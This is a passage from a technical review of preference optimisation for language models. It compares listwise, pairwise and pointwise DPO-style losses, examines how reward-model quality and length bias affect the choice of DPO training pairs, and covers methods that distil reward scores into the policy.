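Liu and colleagues' own method, LiPO-λ, did best. It is pairwise DPO with a weight on each pair:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\psi$ is an answer's label and $\tau$ is its current rank by implicit reward. The first factor is large when the labels differ a lot, and the second when the policy's ranking puts one answer near the top and the other near the bottom. Liu and colleagues compare a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett-Luce loss treats these lists identically. If the policy ranks both correctly, LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst answers about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

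This makes LiPO-λ partly a graded-preference method, and its lead may come more from the grades than from the use of lists. The evaluation also favoured methods that follow the labelling model closely, because Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoints that model rated highest.

Recent papers use listwise methods for both DPO and reward models. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) trains on ranked video captions with the Plackett-Luce form of DPO. For reward models, *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons by strength of preference instead of ranking answers, and assumes that annotators decide faster when their preference is stronger. If that strength is the difference in reward between the two answers, the prompt constant cancels, and the method would have a DPO version even though the comparisons come from different prompts.

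### Judging answers one at a time

A pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer. The best known pointwise method is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024 and named after the psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, such as a thumbs-up from a user. With equal weights for good and bad answers, the loss for an answer with implicit reward $r$ is

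$$L_{\mathrm{good}} = 1-\sigma(r-z), \qquad L_{\mathrm{bad}} = 1-\sigma(z-r)$$

The reference point $z$ is beta times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and training treats it as fixed. KTO can also use preference pairs, by labelling each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad. If the chosen and rejected answers have implicit rewards of 0.4 and −0.1 and $z$ is 0.2, their losses are 0.45 and 0.43, and their pushes are +0.25 and −0.24. A bad answer whose reward is 4 above the reference point gets a push of only 0.02, so a label that contradicts the policy this strongly has little effect on training.

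Splitting a pair into separate examples discards the fact that its answers share a prompt. The chosen answer may be the better of two poor ones, and the rejected answer may be good. The comparison doesn't measure absolute quality, but a pointwise loss still pushes the chosen answer's score above a fixed point and the rejected answer's below it. If a model scores the chosen answer 2.1 and the rejected answer 1.6, the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$ pushes the scores by +0.11 and −0.83 respectively. Most of the update lowers the rejected answer's score, and the average score for the prompt falls. The Bradley-Terry loss gives pushes of +0.38 and −0.38.

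This could be an advantage for a policy. If the implicit rewards are −1.0 and −1.5 because both answers have become less likely, the pushes are +0.73 and −0.18, which mainly restore the chosen answer's likelihood. Plain DPO lacks this correction. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. However, neither of the two pointwise losses in Liu and colleagues' experiments was competitive. One of them regressed implicit rewards on the label values.

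### Eight methods with the same tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four they class as pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). They did not include KTO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues first gave all the methods the same training stages. ORPO and ASFT normally combine fine-tuning and preference training in one loss, so the researchers moved the fine-tuning into a separate first stage. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. They also added a beta parameter to both methods, which had none, and tuning it gave ORPO another 3.5 points and ASFT another 8.3 in the main experiment.

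In that experiment, they fine-tuned each base model on about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then trained it on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For most methods they tried at least six values of beta and three or four learning rates. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct answers on six mathematics tests, and its results come from a different model and dataset.

| Method | AlpacaEval, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
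|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

The AlpacaEval differences among the pairwise methods are small compared with their standard errors of about 0.8 points. Methods using a squared function, a length-normalised score or an odds ratio all did about as well as DPO. The pairwise methods beat the pointwise ones by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval with the 8B model. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise method on Arena-Hard and with Mistral 7B. If the grouping made no difference, the chance of all four pairwise methods outscoring all four pointwise ones would be 1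 in 70, or 1.4%.

The gap isn't universal. With the 3B model it was half a point on AlpacaEval, and on a summarisation task every method except ASFT won over 90% of comparisons. On mathematics, the two groups' results overlapped for the 7B Qwen model but separated for the 14B one.

The classification is also slightly imprecise, because Cal-DPO's loss contains the logistic pairwise term as well as two pointwise ones. ORPO and ASFT are a cleaner comparison, because their preference terms use the same odds and logistic function and differ only in whether the loss takes the difference between the two scores or treats each separately. ORPO, the pairwise method, was ahead by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval and 2.0 on mathematics. The pairwise loss also did better than the pointwise loss with each of two other scores, at both Qwen sizes.

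The tie among the pairwise methods is less surprising given the betas that worked best, which for the 8B model were 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. In the form of IPO that Gorbatovski and colleagues used, the target for the difference in log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, or 500. If training had moved that difference from 0 to 100, DPO's gradient with respect to it would still be 85% of its starting value and IPO's 80%. Over such a range both losses are nearly straight lines, so the curvature that distinguishes them in theory has little effect, and with the same slope they train about the same policy. A reward model can easily move its scores far enough for the curvature to matter, so a tie between two losses in DPO doesn't imply a tie in reward modelling.

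Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses to prompt bias, the tendency of all answers to one prompt to score high or low together. This shared part of the score does not affect pairwise losses. Pointwise losses train the model to remove it, which uses capacity that could have gone into ranking. In a simulation with tiny networks, all the losses ranked equally well when the data had no prompt bias. When it did, the pairwise losses ranked better only at intermediate network sizes. Smaller networks could neither remove the bias nor learn the harder pairs, and larger ones could do both.

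This fits the language-model results, but only because Gorbatovski and colleagues decided afterwards which tasks counted as easy, intermediate or hard. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it should also apply to explicit reward models. The only relevant result so far is consistent with this, since adding separate logistic terms to the Bradley-Terry loss made Hong and colleagues' reward models less accurate. The preference for pairwise losses is therefore one of the better-supported findings that hold in both settings.

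### What a fair comparison needs

Gorbatovski and colleagues' best betas ranged from 0.0003 for NCA to 1.0 for SimPO, so giving every method the same beta would handicap most of them. Each method needs its own search with a similar number of attempts, and the best settings should be chosen on prompts that aren't used for the final comparison. Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to have chosen them on AlpacaEval itself. If 24 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.6 points too high by luck. This probably doesn't explain their main result, because luck would generally have helped the pointwise methods more. With the 8B model, they had 24 to 36 attempts and the pairwise methods had 7 to 24.

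The size of the test limits what any comparison can detect. For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{805}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and a win rate of 50%. The 95% interval is therefore 3.5 points either way. A difference between two policies has a standard error of 2.5 points if their results are independent, so it has to reach about 5 points to stand out. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 19,000 prompts.

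In practice, AlpacaEval can detect smaller differences than this, because its judge outputs probabilities instead of outright wins and length control removes some of the variation. With a standard error of 0.8 points per policy, a difference of about 2.2 points is enough to distinguish two policies. DPO and IPO are only 1.4 points apart with the 8B model, so they still can't be distinguished.

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Retraining the same method with a different random seed gives a different policy, and measuring that variation requires repeating the training. The four seeds in Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics tests seem to have varied the sampling of answers from one trained policy, not the training.

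A fair comparison also needs length control and a judge independent of the source of the training labels. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and a GPT-4 model is AlpacaEval's usual judge, so a method that matches GPT-4's ratings more closely could win without producing better answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked for this with Kimi K2.5, a judge from another developer, and with mathematics problems that need no judge. Both checks supported the advantage of pairwise losses in the larger models.

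A test of transfer also needs an explicit reward model trained with each loss, on the same pairs and from the same starting model as the policy. The experiment would measure ranking accuracy for both the explicit and implicit rewards, and policy quality for both DPO and reinforcement learning against the reward model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained no explicit reward models.

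## Using a better reward model to choose DPO's training pairs

A better reward model can help DPO even if the DPO loss stays exactly as it is, because the reward model can choose the preference pairs. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the policy, often five.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Mark the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and discard the rest.
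4. Run DPO on the resulting pairs.

Some developers then repeat the procedure with the new policy. The prompts need no human labels, so the procedure mainly requires computation. Each round moves the policy's answers further from the text the reward model was trained on.

Several groups have varied only the reward model in this procedure. The choice made a large difference in most of their experiments, but the largest gains came from removing a bias towards long answers. Ordinary ranking accuracy did not reliably predict which reward model would work best.

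### What a single pair keeps of the scores

Suppose the policy writes five answers, A to E, where A is truly the best and E the worst. The table shows four rankings that a reward model might produce.

| Reward model's ranking | Correct pairs out of 10 | Pair for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 10 | A over E |
| A, C, B, D, E | 9 | A over E |
| A, D, C, B, E | 7 | A over E |
| B, A, C, D, E | 9 | B over E |

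Suppose a reward model ranks five answers, from A (best) to E (worst), and DPO trains on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked answers. If the reward model swaps B and C, it orders 9 of the 10 pairs correctly, and correcting the swap leaves DPO's data unchanged. A reward model that reverses B, C and D orders only 7 pairs correctly but still picks A and E, whereas one that swaps A and B orders 9 correctly but picks B as the chosen answer instead of A. Ranking accuracy counts all ten pairs equally, but DPO trains on only one of them, or one in 120 when there are 16 answers.

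*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related objection to ranking accuracy in reinforcement learning. The measure treats every disagreement between the reward model and the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect the policy differently.

Picking a best and a worst answer also discards the size of the scores. If a change to the reward model keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order, DPO's training pairs stay the same, even if the scores now reflect the strength of people's preferences much better. Graded losses for reward models can therefore improve these pairs only if they change which answer comes first or last.

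Consistent errors grow when the pair is chosen from more answers. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.3 with answer length. In a pair of two random answers, the higher-scoring one is longer by 0.34 standard deviations on average. This gap rises to 0.70 between the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers, and to 1.65 with 200 answers. Random errors don't add up in this way, because they favour long answers on some prompts and short ones on others.

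### Reward models without the length bias

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such biases from the reward model's training data. The chosen answer was longer than the rejected one in about 60% of the 700,000 preference pairs they started with. A reward model can therefore get about 60% of the labels right by always preferring the longer answer, without using the prompt.

Liu and colleagues address this by adding training pairs that include answers written for other prompts. If only one answer was written for the prompt, they label it the winner, and if neither was, they label the pair a tie. A long, neatly formatted answer to the wrong question now loses or ties, so length and formatting become worse predictors of the label. Most of these extra examples are easy, so they kept only those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2,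 leaving 2.4 million examples in total, including the original pairs.

An ordinary and a robust reward model were both trained from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model. Each then picked the best and worst of five answers that Gemma-2-9b-it had written to each UltraFeedback prompt, and these pairs were used for DPO. A third reward model, ODIN, learns a separate score for length so that its quality score can exclude length.

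| | Ordinary | ODIN | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: RewardBench | 80.6% | – | 84.2% |
| DPO: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 33.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| DPO: AlpacaEval, plain | 41.1% | 37.1% | 43.3% |
| DPO: MT-Bench | 7.27 | 8.39 | 8.31 |
| DPO: average answer length (characters) | 2,416 | 1,559 | 1,723 |

The robust reward model beat the ordinary one by 3.5 points in ranking accuracy and, when used to choose DPO's training pairs, by 19 points in length-controlled win rate. Correcting for length accounts for most of the win-rate gain. ODIN, which corrects only for length, gives 14.8 of the 19 points, and without length control the robust model's advantage shrinks to 2.2 points. The robust model also trained on more than three times as many examples, which may have helped in other ways.

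DPO with the ordinary reward model probably left the policy worse than it was at the start. Liu and colleagues do not report a score for Gemma-2-9b-it before DPO, but *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47.0% for the same model on the length-controlled benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different sampling settings. If it holds, the robust reward model raised the policy's score by about 5 points, and the other 14 or so points of the 19-point gap come from the ordinary reward model lowering it.

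The gain in ranking accuracy was also uneven. With the robust model, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues didn't test the policies on mathematics or code separately, so their results would not show a loss in either.

The robust reward model also did better in best-of-n sampling, which involves no policy training. When each reward model chose from 64 answers, the ordinary model's selections had a length-controlled win rate of 40.5% and the robust model's had 62.8%. This advantage is about as large as the one after DPO, so a single best-and-worst pair per prompt was enough to transfer it to the policy.

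Huang and colleagues get a similar effect without retraining anything. They assume that a reward is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they look at the rewards of other answers of about the same length, fit a line to them in which the closest lengths count most, and subtract the result:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \bar r(|y|)$$

Here $\bar r(|y|)$ is the typical reward at that length. The figures in this example are invented.

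| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Reward | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Typical reward at that length | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Calibrated reward | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The long answer has the higher reward, but the short one scores better for its length, so calibration makes the short answer the chosen one. The method assumes that long answers are no better than short ones on average. Where extra detail improves an answer, calibration removes some of the reward for quality along with the length bias.

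On RewardBench, the best version of the method raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.1 points. For the DPO experiment, Huang and colleagues used two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, and two reward models, one of them a released version of Yang and colleagues' model with regularised hidden states. Each reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Calibrating all 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

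Calibrated rewards raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points with Llama and about 7 with Gemma, compared with the original rewards. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character also worked well in DPO, but the right penalty depends on the scale of each reward model's scores. Calibration adapts to that scale automatically.

A benchmark that corrects for length favours labels that do the same, so results on other tests are a useful check. Huang and colleagues also averaged scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With one of the original reward models, DPO lowered Gemma's average from 63.7 to 55.3. Both the penalty and the calibration reduced such losses, so the length bias had been harming performance on these tests too.

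### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

All of these win rates come from a language-model judge. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick and colleagues had people compare the trained policies instead. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine reward models. Each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly selected rank that was the same for every reward model. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs, using the same DPO settings, and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days alongside three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes.

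The table lists each policy's Arena score alongside the reward model's accuracy on two other sets of pairs. One contains users' votes on answers from 20 well-known models, and the other contains correct and incorrect answers to questions whose solutions a program can check.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Accuracy on correctness | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
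| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Starting model, no DPO | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Four policies clearly beat the starting model, ArmoRM's may have done so, and the other four scored slightly below it. With everything else held constant, the choice of reward model therefore determined whether DPO improved on the starting model. The effect is still modest, since the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that users would prefer the best policy's answer about 56% of the time.

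The size of the reward model did not predict how well the resulting policy scored. The reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the smaller InternLM2 model produced a higher-scoring policy than the larger one.

Frick and colleagues conclude that pairwise accuracy on human votes is the best predictor they tried. Across the nine rows above, its correlation with the Arena score is 0.71, and they reach 0.80 by concentrating on the kinds of prompt where each reward model is weakest. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any weak area. However, nine reward models are too few to confirm their conclusion. The 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the correlation drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which Frick and some of his co-authors also built.

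Length bias doesn't explain the order either. Huang and colleagues tested ten leading reward models and found only two without a severe length bias, OffsetBias and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. One of them produced one of the four successful policies, and the other produced a policy that scored slightly below the starting model. People do like longer answers to some extent. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models.

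### Labelling solutions to mathematics problems

Whether a mathematical solution is correct doesn't depend on taste or length, which makes it easier to see how labelling errors affect DPO. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,740 solutions to difficult problems, half of them correct. A reward model has to judge each solution separately. Skywork 27B was right 55.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The paper's own 32-billion-parameter model, which reasons at length before giving a verdict, was right 81.7% of the time.

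Seven reward models of varying accuracy were then used to label training data for DPO. The policies were two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the outputs of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Each policy generated four solutions per problem, and the reward model labelled each solution correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer. Solutions labelled correct were then paired one-to-one with solutions labelled incorrect until one kind ran out. This uses more of the reward model's judgements than pairing only the best and worst solutions.

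More accurate reward models consistently produced better policies. With the best reward model, the 7-billion-parameter policy's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 problems. The 8-billion-parameter policy's score on the 2025 problems rose from 30.7% to 35.4%.

Zhou and colleagues list each reward model's correct and incorrect verdicts, so we can estimate how good the resulting pairs would be. The table assumes that half of the solutions are correct, as in the benchmark, and that errors on the two solutions in a pair are independent.

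| Reward model | Accuracy | Correct over incorrect | Both correct or both incorrect | Incorrect over correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra 32B | 81.7% | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 73.7% | 58% | 37% | 5% |

Few pairs teach the policy to prefer a wrong solution to a right one, because that takes two errors at once. Most of the harm comes from about a third of the pairs, which dilute the training data because their solutions are both right or both wrong. The better reward model therefore helps mainly by increasing the share of useful pairs.

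The correlation between the benchmark and the policies' results may look stronger than it would elsewhere, because the same AIME problems appear in both and one of the two policies wrote some of the benchmark's solutions. The amount of training data also varied, because a reward model that labels nearly every solution correct leaves few incorrect ones to pair them with. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem, and the pattern across seven reward models and two policies is better evidence than any single score.

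### One labeller, several losses

If better labels help DPO, they should also help other direct alignment methods. Meng, Xia and Chen tested this in an appendix to *SimPO* (2024). They had originally labelled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PairRM, a small model that compares two answers at a time. In the appendix, they repeated the experiment with the stronger ArmoRM.

With ArmoRM labels, DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. These gains of 7.9 and 9.0 points are larger than the difference between the two losses under either labeller, so a developer would have gained more from switching labels than from switching losses. Some of SimPO's gain may come from new settings, since Meng and colleagues used a beta of 10 and a margin of 3 with the ArmoRM labels.

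*SimPO* also reports that the differences between methods shrink when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good. This holds for DPO and SimPO on plain win rate, where they tied at 47.5% with the ArmoRM labels, but SimPO's lead on length-controlled win rate didn't shrink.

The size of these gains is uncertain. DPO with ArmoRM's labels raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from about 24% to 48% on AlpacaEval, but in Frick and colleagues' experiment, ArmoRM's labels raised a similar Llama model by only 11 Arena points, which is within the margin of error. The two experiments used different amounts of data and different starting models, which could explain some of the gap, but a judge model may also favour ArmoRM's preferred kind of answer more than ordinary users do.

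### Reinforcement learning with better reward models

The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning gains more from a better reward model, although it makes fuller use of one because every score affects the policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues trained policies with PPO against reward models of different sizes. The larger reward models raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 5 points but made little difference on other evaluations. Malik and colleagues found no benefit over a wide range of reward-model accuracy, as the first section described.

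Wang and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a more favourable result. They started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model that they used for DPO and trained it with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both runs used their best reward model, which they had trained with the pair-weighted loss. REINFORCE reached 57.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 85.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.1% and 52.9% for DPO at its best. PPO scored between the two on both benchmarks.

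The DPO runs did not use the reward model, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning uses a good reward model better than DPO does. DPO trained on the human-labelled pairs, whose answers came from other models, while REINFORCE trained on fresh answers generated by the policy itself. Running DPO on the policy's own answers, labelled by the same reward model, would separate the benefit of fresh answers from the benefit of using the scores directly. PPO's weaker result with the same reward model suggests that the algorithm and its settings matter as much as the scores.

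### Which two answers to pair

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more answers per prompt did not reliably improve DPO, although it should give better pairs if the reward model can find good and bad answers. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers per UltraFeedback prompt from two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. As the number of samples grew, the policies' AlpacaEval results fluctuated or got worse.

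To find out why, they measured how far each answer's score was from the average for its prompt, $\mu$, in standard deviations, $\sigma$. They picked the answers with the highest and lowest scores and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. These seven positions give 21 possible pairings. Training each of four starting models on each pairing produced 84 DPO policies.

The best pair usually had its chosen answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ and its rejected answer at $\mu-2\sigma$. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Pairs whose two answers were similar in quality did badly. For example, a chosen answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected answer at $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.6%, but no pair made a policy worse than its starting model.

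The rejected answer seems to cause the problem. When the chosen answer came from the top of the range and the rejected one from $\mu-2\sigma$, results improved as the chosen answer's score rose. If the reward model had overrated the top answers, results would have got worse. Xiao and colleagues also found that pairs of the highest and lowest answers had the lowest training loss, and they suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so poor that the policy can recognise it by a superficial sign, such as a broken sentence, and learns little about what makes a good answer better than an ordinary one.

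They therefore recommend taking the chosen answer from all the samples but the rejected one from only five. Performance then rose steadily up to 200 samples, except for a slight drop at the end with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When a Skywork reward model supplied the scores, performance rose similarly and then levelled off.

They treat the worst of five answers as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five lies at $\mu-1.16\sigma$ on average and falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ only 11% of the time. The method still works, so avoiding the extreme probably matters more than hitting $\mu-2\sigma$ exactly.

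The gain over ordinary practice is also small. With 400 samples per prompt, the recommended pairs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best-and-worst pairs. But Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples per prompt, so 80 times as many samples raised the win rate by about one point and the Arena-Hard score by 2.1 points.

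These results also limit what a better reward model can achieve. Suppose the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, and both follow normal distributions. The average difference in quality between the best and worst of $n$ answers, in standard deviations, is

$$\Delta_n = \rho\, R_n$$

where $R_n$ is the expected range of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.33 for five and 5.49 for 200. Improving the reward model's correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the difference for five answers from 1.16 to 1.40. Keeping the old reward model and sampling about eight answers instead of five would do the same. If a wider gap were all that DPO needed, both changes would go on helping, yet more samples soon stopped doing so. A more accurate reward model is likely to help mainly in choosing the top answer, because almost any moderately bad answer will do for the other half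 of the pair.

### Implicit rewards as labellers

A developer without a suitable reward model can score answers with the implicit reward of an existing DPO policy. The ranking results described earlier are evidence against doing this for general conversation. Lambert and colleagues also found that the implicit rewards of released DPO models did worse than explicit reward models on established preference test sets and had more variable scores.

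Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers may add to the problem. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long answers tend to have rewards further from zero than short ones. The best and worst of five answers would then both tend to be long, regardless of their quality. Huang and colleagues also applied their length calibration to implicit rewards, but only to measure ranking accuracy.

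When a policy's own implicit reward is used to label its training pairs, every label matches the policy's existing ranking. The labels can therefore strengthen the policy's preferences but can't correct them. Any correction has to come from another model or a person.

### Pairs made without a reward model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a much cheaper way to make pairs. It proposes that DPO can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than what the policy already writes. In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one, with no reward model scoring either. On a set of 11 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model from the same base whose preference data relied on GPT-4o's judgements.

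This is possible in principle because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so faults that both answers share largely cancel. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, by contrast, would lower the policy to the smaller model's level.

The bigger model's answer is not always the better one, so many labels must be wrong. But the errors probably differ from prompt to prompt, and random errors do less harm than a consistent bias. In line with this explanation, when GPT-4o replaced the size rule for choosing the better answer, the policy did worse on length-controlled AlpacaEval and its answers were about 200 characters longer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes the lower score to GPT-4o's preference for long answers. A judge that is more accurate on individual pairs can therefore be a worse labeller if its errors are all biased in the same direction.

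The size rule can compare answers from two different models, but it can't rank several answers from one policy, as the reward models above did. It also doesn't show that label quality is unimportant. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, pairs with a small difference in quality were the least useful, as the hypothesis predicts, and a better reward model is one way to find pairs with a large difference.

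Recent open training recipes use both approaches. For Tülu 3 (late 2024), the Allen Institute for AI collected answers from many models, including its own policy, and had GPT-4o rate them. In 2025, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute used the size rule for reasoning data when training SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 respectively, taking chosen answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Research on repeated rounds of DPO still relies on labelling models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares ways of selecting pairs during training, labels them with reward models ranging from an old DeBERTa model to an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and uses GPT-5 models as judges.

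## Training the policy on reward scores instead of labels

When a reward model picks the best and worst of several answers for DPO, only their order reaches the policy. A pair with a score difference of 0.2 has the same effect as one with a difference of 3.0. Several methods also pass on the size of the difference, by training the policy until its implicit reward difference matches the reward model's score difference. The simplest version uses squared error:

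$$L = \big((r_1 - r_2) - (\beta\rho_1 - \beta\rho_2)\big)^2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta\rho_1$ and $\beta\rho_2$ are the policy's implicit rewards for them. The prompt constant cancels when one implicit reward is subtracted from the other, as in DPO, and neither answer needs a label. The soft-target loss that Kim and colleagues used for graded preferences can also train the policy on these scores, with $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ as the target probability.

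The table compares these losses on the two pairs. "Push" is how strongly a training step raises the implicit reward difference $d$.

| Loss | Score difference | Value of $d$ it aims for | Push at $d=0$ | Push at $d=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | No finite value | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| DPO | 3.0 | No finite value | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Squared | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
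| Soft target | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Soft target | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

At the start of training, the pair with the larger difference counts 15 times as much as the other under the squared loss and 9 times as much under the soft target. When $d$ reaches 0.5 for the pair with the smaller difference, both losses reduce it, while DPO keeps increasing it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, call the squared version distilled DPO. They prove that if the pairs cover every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the reinforcement-learning objective. This holds for any finite reward, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

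Reward scores also give targets that are consistent across pairs. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C. If IPO fits each labelled pair to a difference of 1, A ends up 2 above C. Adding a label that prefers A to C should favour A further, but it shrinks the gap to 1.33 because this pair's target is also 1. Fisch and colleagues prove the same effect for longer chains. A reward model's score differences can't conflict in this way. If A scores 0.5 more than B and B scores 1.0 more than C, A must score 1.5 more than C.

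### Reward-aware preference optimisation

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, combine these losses into one formula, extending a method that NVIDIA had used to train its Nemotron-4 340B model:

$$L = D\big[\,\beta\rho_1 - \beta\rho_2 \;\big\|\; \eta\,(r_1 - r_2)\,\big]$$

$D$ measures distance, and $\eta$ rescales the reward model's scores. The squared distance gives distilled DPO. The other distance the paper uses is the KL divergence between the two preference probabilities, which gives the soft-target loss. Several familiar methods are special cases that replace the score difference with a constant.

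| Method | Distance | Target for the implicit reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinity |
| Conservative DPO, 10% wrong labels | KL | 2.2 |
| IPO | Squared | 0.5 |
| Distilled DPO | Squared | $\eta\,(r_1 - r_2)$ |
| Soft target from scores | KL | $\eta\,(r_1 - r_2)$ |

SimPO fits less well. Sun and colleagues derive SimPO without its margin term by assuming a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to answer length, which they admit no valid probability distribution can satisfy. Such a reference would also subtract a fixed amount per token, whereas SimPO divides by length.

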